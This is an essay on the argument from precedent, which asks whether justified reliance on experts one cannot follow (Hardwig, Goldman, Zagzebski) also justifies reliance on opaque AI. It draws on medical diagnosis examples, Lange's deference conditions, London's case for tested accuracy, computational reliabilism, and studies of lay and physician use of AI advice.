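# Does relying on experts we cannot follow justify relying on opaque AI?

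## Opaque experts, opaque machines and the argument from precedent

People act every day on the word of doctors, engineers and weather forecasters whose reasoning they could not reconstruct. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means holding a belief based on evidence that someone else has and that the believer may be unable to assess. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the same specialist work, and even the people who build them often cannot follow how they reach a result. In the argument from precedent, some philosophers claim that because we justifiably rely on experts whose reasons we cannot follow, we may rely on opaque AI in the same way.

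Suppose a specialist tells a patient that a scan shows cancer. The patient asks why, and the specialist points to a pale patch and says something about its edges. The explanation is honest, but it doesn't help the patient, who could not tell this patch from a harmless one. Now suppose an AI system also finds cancer in the same images, and the patient cannot follow that verdict either. If it was reasonable to believe the specialist, why would it be unreasonable to believe the machine?

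### The argument in steps

Ross (2022) gives one of the clearest versions of the argument in *AI and the expert*, beginning with how ordinary this kind of dependence is. People decide whether to flee a hurricane, or whether it is safe to live near a nuclear power station, based on reasoning that is opaque to nearly all of them. A doctor can explain a diagnosis only up to a point, since a patient would need something like medical training to follow all of it, and nobody calls the patient irresponsible for lacking that training. Ross then finds "no special reason" to accept opaque processes from human experts in high-stakes work but refuse them when a machine runs them.

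Set out in steps, with the main point of dispute after each, the argument runs:

1. We rely on experts without grasping their reasons. (Hardly anyone denies this, but critics ask whether experts are opaque in the way AI systems are.)
2. This reliance is often justified. (The quarrel is over what justifies it: the expert's record, the agreement of other experts, the expert's duty to answer for mistakes, or the institutions that certify experts.)
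3. So justified reliance does not need reasons that the person relying can understand. (Critics reply that it may still need reasons that somebody can check, or an expert who can respond to questions.)
4. So the opacity of AI is no bar to accepting its decisions. (Critics say that this does not follow if AI lacks whatever did the justifying in step 2, and that "accepting a decision" covers cases in which nobody asked the person affected.)

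Step 3 follows from step 2. If understanding were necessary for justified reliance, there could be no justified reliance without it, and step 2 gives many cases where there is. Step 4 also requires that whatever justifies reliance on experts can be had for machines. Ross recognizes this. Ross takes the case for step 2 from the philosopher John Hardwig, who defended deference to experts in the 1980s, and argues separately that the features that make experts worth believing are not essentially human. Ross concedes that the argument would fail if an expert's desire to promote the greater good turned out to be indispensable, because the relation between expert and layperson would then be no model for AI.

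The conclusion also doesn't show that the patient should believe any particular machine, only that opacity is no bar to doing so. Ross would first ask whether a transparent process could do the task equally well, and then whether the benefits of success outweigh both the harm of failing and the harm of not attempting the task. If a hospital could read scans just as accurately with a system its doctors understood, it would have good reason to use that system.

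The argument also doesn't require an AI system to be an expert. Majszak and Sartori (2026) make this point in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, replying to Boisseau's recent attack on the analogy. On their view, the argument needs only the claim that AI can be a source of epistemic authority, meaning roughly a source well enough placed on some subject that others have reason to defer to it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls such systems "artificial epistemic authorities". Like Ross, Lange starts from the fact that people routinely leave diagnosis to doctors, the reading of statutes to lawyers and the accuracy of accounts to auditors, often without understanding the reasons.

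According to the related double standard argument, AI should not have to be more transparent than the human decision-makers we already accept. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) comes close to this argument in observing that humans are "fundamentally opaque" and that we trust them anyway. Ross deliberately picks a narrower comparison, with specialists. We expect ordinary people who make important decisions to give an explanation that makes sense to most others, but we excuse specialists from this.

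### Two kinds of opacity

"Cannot follow" means different things in the two halves of the scan example. The patient cannot follow the specialist's reasoning, but another radiologist can look at the same patch and agree, or object that it is scar tissue. This is layperson opacity, where the person relying on the reasoning cannot follow it but other specialists can. With the AI system, it may be that nobody knows how these images led to that finding, including the patient, the radiologist and the engineers who built the system. This is full opacity, where nobody can follow the process behind an output, even the system's makers.

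The standard definition of epistemic opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the parts that matter to whether its result deserves belief. Humphreys also defines a stronger notion: a process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all those elements. Humphreys thought most processes in computational science were essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

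Because the definition names a person and a time, it can describe the specialist's reasoning as opaque to the patient and much less opaque to other radiologists. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, notes that conventional accounts trace opacity to limits in people, including a lack of technical skill and, in Humphreys's case, the nature of the person. Training can supply the missing skill, but it can't help anyone follow a process that no human mind could survey.

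A fully opaque system need not be essentially opaque, though. Nobody can follow it today, but better tools may make that possible next year. Humphreys similarly allows that the opacity in applying a simulation model would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that only a computer can now work through.

The word "all" also makes the definition very demanding. No radiologist knows every step by which the eye and brain pick out a suspicious patch, so under a literal reading, radiologists are opaque even to themselves. The philosopher Claus Beisbart proposes treating opacity as a matter of degree, measured by how hard it is for humans to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise. This is a more useful way to compare a radiologist with a machine, and it leaves open how much they differ in opacity.

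Modern AI systems are opaque mostly because of their size and the way they store what they have learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose models contain billions or trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and spread information so widely across them that researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Anyone with access to a model can read every parameter and still not know why it found cancer, for example.

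In a blog post, *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) claims that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to the output of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, in real time, and perhaps not always afterwards. In the comments, Schliesser agreed with a reader that this opacity is of the same character as the opacity we face in relying on human experts. Other readers objected. When one asked whether cars and refrigerators were opaque too, since the reader had no idea how they worked, another replied that this personal ignorance was irrelevant and that the question was whether the relevant experts could trace a failure back to its cause. Another commenter said that a ruler can send an auditor into a bureaucracy afterwards to find out why it acted as it did, but that no such auditor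 exists for a language model.

The objectors are right that there is a difference: if the specialist misreads the scan, a colleague can often say where the reading went wrong. If the AI system misreads it, the hospital can learn that it was wrong, and over many patients how often it is wrong, without learning why. Lange makes the related point that even a doctor who gives no reasons works within a framework that other doctors share, so they can reconstruct some of the thinking. It is less clear that this difference should matter to the patient, who wants to know whether the scan shows cancer. A source that makes fewer errors might serve that purpose better, even if nobody can explain them, than one whose errors colleagues can explain.

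### Reasons about the scan and reasons about the source

The pale patch the specialist points to is a first-order reason because it bears directly on whether there is cancer. The specialist's training, licence and record are second-order reasons because they bear on whether the specialist is likely to be right about such things. The patient can judge very little from the patch but quite a lot from the licence. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes patients' trust in clinicians as legitimate on similar second-order grounds, because a clinician's training, experience and knowledge systems generally put them in a better position than the patient to make medical recommendations.

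In these terms, step 3 is the claim that second-order reasons can be enough for the person relying. We can have some of these reasons for relying on an AI system. It has no medical degree, but its developers can test it on thousands of old scans for which doctors later confirmed the correct diagnosis, and publish how often it was right.

But some second-order reasons depend on other people having had the first-order ones. Examiners passed the specialist partly because they could follow the specialist's reasoning. *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse* (Boyd 2023) lists the marks by which outsiders identify experts, which include giving reasons and responding to criticism as well as credentials and professional accomplishments. Boyd's example of what goes wrong without reasons and responses to criticism is a report by the consulting firm McKinsey, which estimated that generative AI could add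 up to $4.4 trillion to the global economy. Dozens of news outlets repeated the figure. The report cited a proprietary database and the experience of more than 100 experts, none of whom it named. Boyd objects that nobody could have investigated the figure even if they had wanted to, though Boyd thinks taking an expert's word is often perfectly rational, and most readers could not have checked the economics anyway.

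McKinsey was withholding its reasons, whereas the makers of an AI system may have none to withhold. Either way, critics have no reasoning to examine. Those who defend reliance on AI can answer that a test of accuracy doesn't require any, since a machine's findings can be checked against biopsies. Much of the disagreement over step 4 is about whether a record of such checks can replace the other marks of expertise or only add to them.

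### Reliance and trust

In everyday speech, people "trust" both a good clock and a good friend, but this debate needs to distinguish reliance from trust. Reliance is counting on something to work. Trust, in the stronger sense, is counting on someone who can be held to answer. The owner of a slow clock may be annoyed and buy another, but it would be odd to demand an explanation from the clock. A patient whose specialist barely glanced at the scan has a complaint against the specialist, who owes the patient a reply.

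Hatherley (2025), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, applies the distinction to AI systems, arguing that they can be reliable and people can rely on them, but people cannot trust them because they are not capable of trustworthiness. This leaves open whether patients need trust at all. *Of Opaque Oracles*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, argues that reliance on an opaque system does not require trust, and uses AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example from scientific practice. The paper argues against the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who had claimed that if deep neural networks are essentially opaque, there is nobody scientists could trust to understand everything such a network has learned in training.

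AI may fit neither model. Duede, writing on deep learning in science, argues that our justification for believing instruments reliable differs from our justification for believing experts reliable, and that belief in the reliability of deep learning reduces to neither. Majszak and Sartori reply to this kind of worry that the categories "instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other. If Duede is right, the precedent of experts can still show that understanding is unnecessary at step 3, but the positive case for believing a machine must come from elsewhere.

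### Believing, taking advice and being subject to a decision

Step 4 is about accepting "decisions", but the scan example so far contains only a claim, that the patient has cancer, which the patient either believes or does not. Deciding what to do about it is a separate matter. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) draw almost the same distinction in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They argue that a black-box diagnosis might justify a clinician in believing that a patient has cancer without justifying chemotherapy, which also calls for moral considerations. A patient who is advised to have treatment has to weigh how bad the treatment is, how bad a mistake would be and what sort of life is worth having afterwards. The patient can also refuse, or ask for a biopsy first.

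If the AI system's finding goes to an insurer, and the insurer's own system denies payment for the treatment, the patient is subject to a decision rather than relying on anyone. The decision takes effect whether or not the patient finds it believable. People who defer to doctors usually choose to, and it is not clear that their choice is a precedent for cases where people have no choice. Ross intends the argument to cover some such decisions, including those on loans, hiring and parole, but warns that even a framework built to permit opaque AI would rule out many of the notorious systems already in use.

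### Three positions

There are three positions on this argument. One holds that tested accuracy is enough, so a patient may rely on a system with a good record at reading scans even if nobody understands it. Another holds that trust requires people who are answerable, and that even a machine with an excellent record does not give patients something they are entitled to from a doctor. The third, which Ross holds, is that trust depends on institutions. Patients can believe a doctor they have never met because licensing boards and professional bodies have checked the doctor's competence and can withdraw the licence, and comparable bodies could do the same for machines.

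## Why it can be rational to believe an expert one cannot follow

All three positions assume that a patient can rationally believe a specialist whose reasoning the patient cannot follow. This is step 2 of the argument from precedent, which rests on Hardwig's work. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig 1985) begins with things Hardwig believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that a stalling car needs its carburettor rebuilt. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much for one lifetime.

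### Good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons

In the scan example, the specialist has evidence that the patient has cancer, while the patient has none. But the patient may have good reasons to believe that the specialist has good reasons for the diagnosis. Hardwig thinks this is enough to make a layperson's belief in an expert's claim rational. The layperson needs to know that the expert has carried out the kind of inquiry that would turn up evidence about the claim.

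This is easy to accept when B is merely busy. A driver who takes a garage attendant's word about the oil could have checked the dipstick. Hardwig argues that it also holds in much worse cases, where B:

1. has not done the inquiry that would produce the evidence
2. is not competent to do it, and perhaps never could be
3. cannot judge how good A's evidence is
4. may not even understand the evidence, or how it supports p

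The patient may be in all four positions at once. Hardwig admits that he is in the same positions with respect to relativity, after struggling unsuccessfully with first-year calculus.

Hardwig calls B's belief rational in such a case because the alternative is worse. If B is irrational, so is nearly everyone in a complex society about many things, and people become less rational as their society learns more. Hardwig finds that paradoxical, and it seems like a good reason to reject the theory of rationality that implies it.

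Anyone can do without experts on a few subjects. According to Hardwig, someone who tried to do so on every subject would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs". A talented patient with several spare years could learn to read scans, but would still depend on the physicists who designed the scanner and the chemists who made the drugs. Hardwig thinks that even a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up a little and then make their own diagnosis. Many people would still feel that B ought to read up on the subject and stop depending on A. Hardwig traces this feeling to the ideal of thinking for oneself, which Kant expressed as a maxim.

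B can ask other doctors whether A is competent, but then B depends on them too. B can also raise objections, and A may admit that one is good. But only people with A's training can tell whether an objection is good, so B may have to accept that an objection fails while still finding it convincing.

Hardwig leaves B some grounds for refusing to defer. A may have a stake in the answer, may be acting in bad faith, for example by lying or refusing to admit an embarrassing mistake, or may be covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure from them. These charges matter less among specialists, who can test a biased colleague's argument and find its flaws. Because the patient can't do that, the specialist's honesty matters much more to the patient than to another radiologist.

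Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics article with 99 authors, who fired a beam of photons into a detector at Stanford to study short-lived "charmed" particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups went through millions of pictures and measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

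Hardwig gives two possible answers to whether anyone knew that the article's result was correct, and leaves the choice to the reader. Either a person can know something second-hand, without having the evidence for it and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the group knew the result and no single member did. On both answers, people who insist on having all the evidence themselves have to give up most of modern science.

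### Where the chain has to end

Hardwig adds that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence, because nobody can establish a claim just by finding out what other people believe. This condition matters a great deal for AI. The physicists could meet it if, for each number in their article, somebody on the team had measured it. The patient's chain has one link and ends with a specialist who has seen the patch and knows what such patches mean.

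Now suppose the verdict comes from a fully opaque system. The patient believes the radiologist, who believes the system because its developers have tested it. The developers can explain their tests, but not the verdict. Hardwig's formula requires the chain to end with someone who has good reasons to believe p. It is doubtful that the system can fill that role, even though it processed the images, because it is doubtful that a program for sorting images believes anything.

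A better reply is that Hardwig's condition is too strict, because it depends on a narrow idea of evidence. Hardwig argues that B's reasons for believing A are not evidence for p, because the case for p gets no stronger when B finds out that A has evidence. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this and counts B's good reasons for believing A as evidence for p. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, agrees that Hardwig's notion of evidence is needlessly restrictive and reports that recent work has moved away from it. *Evidence of Expert's Evidence Is Evidence* (2015) gives a probabilistic argument against Hardwig. It applies a theorem about when support passes along a chain, here from the expert's testimony to the expert's having evidence, and from there to p.

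To see why the critics seem to be right, suppose 10% of patients like this one have cancer, and the specialist reports cancer in 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 such patients, the specialist reports cancer in 90 who have it and 45 who don't. So a patient who hears "cancer" should raise their estimate from 10% to 90 out of 135, or about 67%. The report is evidence in the ordinary sense, because it raises the probability of cancer. The calculation is the same for a machine with the same error rates, whether or not anybody knows why it gave its report.

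I don't think this makes Hardwig's condition useless, though.

There is still a real difference between relying on an expert and relying on an opaque system. We can trace the claim that the system is usually right about scans like this one back to the pathologists who examined tissue from earlier patients and recorded whether it was cancer, but we can't trace the claim that this scan shows cancer back to anyone who established it. So if a radiologist disputes the system's finding, we can defend the finding only by citing the system's record.

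### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In a later paper (1991), Hardwig called trust in experts at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects that if the trust were blind, it could hardly be rational. Goldman imagines a listener sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. It seems reasonable to believe the speaker. Then the listener looks and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The listener may have learned nothing about the cars, but no longer has any reason to believe the descriptions. Laypeople can discover such facts about experts too, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence they can use when two experts disagree. The table applies them to the scan.

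| Source of evidence | The specialist | The AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Points to the patch and can answer another doctor's objections | May come with an explanation, which need not report what produced the verdict |
| Agreement from others | A second radiologist reads the scan | A radiologist or a second system reads the scan |
| Appraisals and credentials | Exams, a licence, the opinion of colleagues | A regulator's approval, an outside evaluation |
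| Interests and biases | May earn money from further treatment | Has no income to protect, but its seller does |
| Track record | Patients can seldom find one | Developers can test it on thousands of old scans |

The first two sources, the specialist's own arguments and the agreement of other experts, help a patient less than one might expect. Most of what a specialist says to support a diagnosis is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a layperson can't tell whether it is true, so the patient has to go by how well the specialist handles objections. Agreement helps only if the second opinion is at least partly independent. Goldman proves that a second expert adds nothing if they would have agreed with the first whether the first was right or wrong.

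Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. Examiners pass a candidate who has mastered the methods they think fundamental and accepts what they take to be the basic facts of the field. Nobody can examine a fully opaque system in this way. A regulator can check how the developers built and tested it, and how often it is right, so its credentials depend mostly on its track record.

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a layperson to find out. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange suggests that AI may have an advantage here because it works without the social and economic pressures on human experts. The program itself is free of those pressures, but patients learn about its accuracy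 from people, and a company that tests its own product has much the same interest in a favourable result as a drug company that sponsors its own trial.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the layperson's best source of evidence. But to check whether an expert has been right in the past, the layperson seems to need the right answers, and anyone who had those would not need the expert. Worsnip thinks this is a serious problem, because people can easily see who has the status of an expert but not who is reliable, and status doesn't guarantee reliability.

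Goldman argues that laypeople can identify experts by their track records, because a claim that only experts can assess at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. Today only someone with astronomical training can say whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must have some way of knowing that other people lack, and a layperson can work this out without learning any astronomy. Laypeople can likewise judge a mechanic by whether the repairs work. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine that helps out of tens of thousands. Once laypeople have identified a few experts in this way, they have some reason to believe the people those experts train or recommend.

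A cancer diagnosis is harder for a layperson to check than an eclipse prediction. The patient can't interpret the biopsy and has to take a pathologist's word for it, so the check still depends on an expert, though a different one with different evidence. The AI system has an advantage here because its developers can test it on many old cases at once, while the specialist sees new cases one at a time and may never learn how some of them turned out. Goldman's own conclusion about laypeople's ability to judge experts is mixed. For instance, a juror choosing between two expert witnesses has no opportunity to look up their records.

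### How much weight a verdict should get

Suppose the patient has done all this and has good reason to think the specialist, or the system, is far better at reading scans. The patient also has their own reasons to doubt the verdict, since they feel well and the patch looks harmless to them. How should the patient treat those reasons?

According to preemption, an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons for belief. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, adapts this idea from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. For Zagzebski, people are justified in treating someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to get the truth by believing what the authority believes than by trying to work it out themselves. The account also includes a content-independence condition, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*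 reproduces from Zagzebski's 2012 book: if the authority had believed the opposite, that would have been a reason to believe the opposite.

The main argument for preemption is about accuracy. Suppose the authority is right about 90% of scans and the patient about 60%, and their errors are unrelated. The authority will be right and the patient wrong in 36% of cases (0.9 × 0.4), and the patient will be right and the authority wrong in 6% (0.1 × 0.6). So when they disagree, the authority is right six times out of seven. A patient who always defers is right 90% of the time, while one who sticks to their own view in a random third of the disagreements is right only 80%.

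An ideal reasoner could give their own view a tiny weight without doing worse. But people tend to be overconfident, so defenders of preemption, Worsnip notes, think the best policy for real people is to set their own assessment aside entirely. Worsnip finds this most plausible when the layperson is incompetent, like someone with no technical training who tries to work out from raw climate data whether humans are warming the planet.

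The obvious objection is that experts sometimes say absurd things. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) discusses a doctor whose advice has always been sound but who one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, which the patient clearly should not do. Preemptionists can answer that the patient should stop treating this doctor as an authority. Jäger reports the philosopher Thomas Grundmann's proposal that laypeople can tell when to do so by noticing that other authorities disagree, that the expert has made a mistake in logic, or that the claim has false implications in another field, none of which takes medical knowledge. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey thinks that absurd testimony still counts against preemption, because people need their own reasons to recognise it as absurd. Worsnip replies that this argument is more convincing against deferring to a single expert than against deferring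 to a broad consensus, since well-established science can sound absurd too.

On the total evidence view, people should weigh the authority's verdict as one strong reason among the others they have. In the example above, the patient who overrode the authority did so at random. Someone who could tell which disagreements were the 6% would do better than 90%. So a lot depends on whether laypeople ever have reasons good enough to identify the authority's mistakes. Lackey (2016), in *To preempt or not to preempt*, holds that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them.

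### Lange's four conditions

Lange applies both views to AI and favors total evidence. Lange admits that preemption looks even more attractive for machines than for people, because some machines are very accurate in narrow fields and don't get tired. But Lange thinks the standard objections also get stronger. A very good record may lead users to assume that the system's output already reflects whatever they know. The system shows no hesitation or self-doubt, so users get fewer warnings when it goes wrong. And a doctor who replaces their own reasons with an unexplained output is left with no medical reasons.

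So Lange proposes that users should defer to a system of proven reliability unless at least one of four conditions holds:

- **Domain mismatch.** The question is outside the area for which the developers validated the system. It learned from scans of adults, for example, and this patient is a child.
- **Undermined reliability.** There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as a hospital audit that found the system often mistakes one kind of scar for cancer.
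- **Conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- **Novel evidence.** The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. The patient may know, say, that they had surgery at that very spot years ago.

If any of these holds, the user should withhold deference or reconsider it. This view is closer to preemption than Lange's label suggests. A patient who meets none of the conditions defers, as Zagzebski would advise, and the first three conditions are much like Grundmann's grounds for no longer treating someone as an authority. The views differ mainly on the fourth condition, which a layperson can sometimes meet without any skill at reading scans, because the patient with the old scar is reporting a fact and doesn't need to interpret the image.

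Lange sees another benefit in doctors continuing to weigh their own reasons, since those who always defer may lose the skill needed to catch a mistake. But Lange concedes that few current systems would easily qualify for deference. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when one of the four conditions applies. These requirements concern testing and monitoring, so greater capability alone does not meet them. Lange thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close to meeting them.

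### Lay people, physicians and wrong advice

To study how people use AI advice, Xu, Hu and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole (*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 2025). Each person judged 12 images, once with an AI system's advice and once without it. The researchers chose the images so that the system was right about 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only the system's prediction and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or a plain-language explanation written by a large language model.

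On their own, the lay participants were right 69.7% of the time, and with the advice they were right 75.8% of the time. The average hides large movements in both directions:

| Change in lay accuracy (percentage points) | Prediction only | With language-model explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 |
| Overall | +4.8 | +7.7 |

A piece of wrong advice did more harm than a piece of right advice did good, but the system was right five times as often as it was wrong. If a worse system were right less than about 61% of the time and people reacted to it the same way, its advice with a written explanation would make them less accurate.

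The explanations seem to have worked by persuading people. Lay participants trusted them even when dermatologists had rated them as poor. In one case the system mistook an irregular but benign mole for melanoma, and the language model supported the diagnosis by explaining that one half of the mole did not match the other. This illustrates Hardwig's third inability, because someone who can't judge the evidence gains little protection from seeing it and may just become more willing to agree.

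The lay participants would have scored 83.3% if they had copied the system every time, 7.5 points more than they managed by combining its advice with their own judgment. Lange's conditions gave them no reason to hold back either. The images were of the kind the system was built for, nobody had warned of recurring errors, no other authority disagreed, and the participants had only the same picture that the system had. If they had known the system's record, Lange's rule would have required them to defer on all 12 images, including the two it got wrong. So for people with no relevant skill and no information of their own, the result favours deferring over weighing their own impression of the picture.

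The same researchers gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in each of 12 images from an open-ended range of possibilities. Wrong advice from the AI barely changed the physicians' accuracy. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a non-expert uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

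That may well be right, but the numbers support it less strongly than they seem to. Without help, the physicians' first answer was correct only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice from the system could hardly lower their accuracy. They also rejected a lot of good advice, since their first answers with the system's help were right about 33% of the time, when copying it would have given about 79%. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the system more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

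The physicians in the experiment also could not examine patients or ask about their history. They therefore had no chance to get information that the system did not have, which is what Lange's fourth condition most depends on. In a clinic they often would have that chance, so the case for weighing the system's verdict against other reasons is much stronger there than these scores suggest.

But those reasons count only if clinicians form them before the AI's answer influences their judgment. Both groups did worse on the images the AI got wrong when they saw its answer before giving their own. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before looking at the AI's suggestion, although final accuracy across all the images was about the same in either order.

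## The case that tested accuracy is enough

Lange thinks users should defer only to systems that have been proven reliable. Some philosophers think this proof is enough, whether or not anyone understands how the system works. Alex John London made the best-known case for this view in 2019, writing about medicine, where one might expect the demand for explanations to be strongest.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

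London starts with Aristotle, who noticed that people with long experience often get better results than people who know only the theory. For example, someone who has learned that eating chicken keeps people healthy, but can't say why, is more likely to keep people healthy than someone who knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean. A full expert knows both things, but if we can have only one, Aristotle thought we should prefer knowledge of the particulars, because it does more to help us act successfully.

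Structural engineers know what loads a bridge must carry and how its materials behave, and they can explain to a town council why a cheaper design would be weaker. London agrees that such explanations are valuable, since they let outsiders judge a decision and hold the engineer to account for avoidable mistakes. But engineers can give them only because they understand the causes in their field unusually well.

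Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before learning its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism remains uncertain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) reports that other writers make the same point about penicillin and electroconvulsive therapy, though it goes on to argue against London.

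These examples answer an objection to the argument from precedent that the example of the specialist and the scan could not. Critics can say that the specialist is no precedent for a system nobody understands, because other radiologists can follow the specialist's reasoning even if the patient can't. But when nobody knew how aspirin worked, people were still right to take it, because they had good evidence that it did. Aspirin is only a partial precedent, though, because every tablet is the same, while an AI system produces a new result for every scan.

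London also thinks that explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. It took a series of clinical trials to show that the theory was false, and until then surgeons performed a more aggressive operation than their patients needed. Researchers also stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early, because people at high risk of lung cancer who took them were getting more lung cancer and dying more often than those who did not.

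Where doctors know little about causes, London prefers a well-tested system to an explained one. Suppose a hospital can choose between an opaque system that finds 90 of every 100 cancers and a simpler one that finds 85. Choosing the simpler one means missing five more cancers per hundred, so the hospital needs to show what patients get in return. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when no such benefit has been shown.

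London's position is more demanding than it may sound. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks developers have tested it on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test the system on several datasets from different places, compare it with ordinary care in trials measuring results that matter to patients, and keep checking it after hospitals start using it.

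### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism is a theory of why the tests London recommends to hospitals justify belief. It holds that belief in a system's output is justified if the system is shown to be reliable, whether or not anyone understands its workings. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it in 2018 for computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma apply it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates doses of chemotherapy. On their account, medical staff are justified in trusting a dose because it comes from an algorithm that gets doses right most of the time.

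Durán and Jongsma argue that looking inside the system would not settle the matter. Suppose the developers add a second program that draws a heat map showing which parts of the scan led to the verdict. The doctor needs a reason to believe the heat map too, and if that reason is a third program, the same problem comes up again. At some point somebody has to rely on a program because it has proved reliable, so the doctor might as well do that with the first one.

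But a good record can also be luck. If a thousand developers each build a system that guesses at random whether a scan shows cancer, and half the scans do, then on average about one of those systems will get the first ten scans right. Its record is perfect, and its next verdict is worth no more than a coin toss. The formal statement of computational reliabilism rests on this contrast: the next results of a reliable system are more likely to be right than those of an unreliable system that was right by luck. That sets no minimum level of accuracy, so most of the work falls to the evidence that the system is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four kinds:

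- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the system's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** They check whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is a by-product of some arbitrary choice in building it.
- **A history of implementations.** They look at where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists evaluate the system and endorse it or refuse to.

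Durán and Jongsma point out that some of these need adjusting for medical AI. A weather simulation contains equations that a physicist can recognise and defend. A network trained on scans contains no such theory, so experts can endorse little beyond its results and the way its developers built it.

They also add transparency to the list, and at one point call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency. The more defensible position is that examining the inside of the system can add useful evidence but is not required.

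A reliable result does not settle what to do, as with the cancer diagnosis that might not justify chemotherapy. If an algorithm correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

### Simulated patients and real ones

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a *Science* study of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system for diagnosing patients. MAI-DxO directs several AI agents that work like a panel of doctors, questioning the patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis.

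The researchers had described their method in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and turned each into a kind of interview. A doctor or an AI system decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the "Gatekeeper", holds the case file and reveals findings on request. The 2026 study added more typical cases from an emergency department. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results:

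| Share of correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Complex journal cases | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The 83% to 36% comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that the physicians were general practitioners and general internists, whereas in practice such cases usually go to specialists or to teams from several specialties, none of whom took part. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison because they are closer to what general physicians see, and the gap there is still 33 points.

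A separate study in *Science*, published a few months earlier, tested OpenAI's o1 model on real emergency cases. It reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of them, compared with 55% for physicians, as Semafor reported in *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). OpenAI released o1 in 2024, so newer models would probably do better. Even so, epocrates, in *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), advised clinicians to use such systems for second opinions until researchers had tested them on new patients as they arrive.

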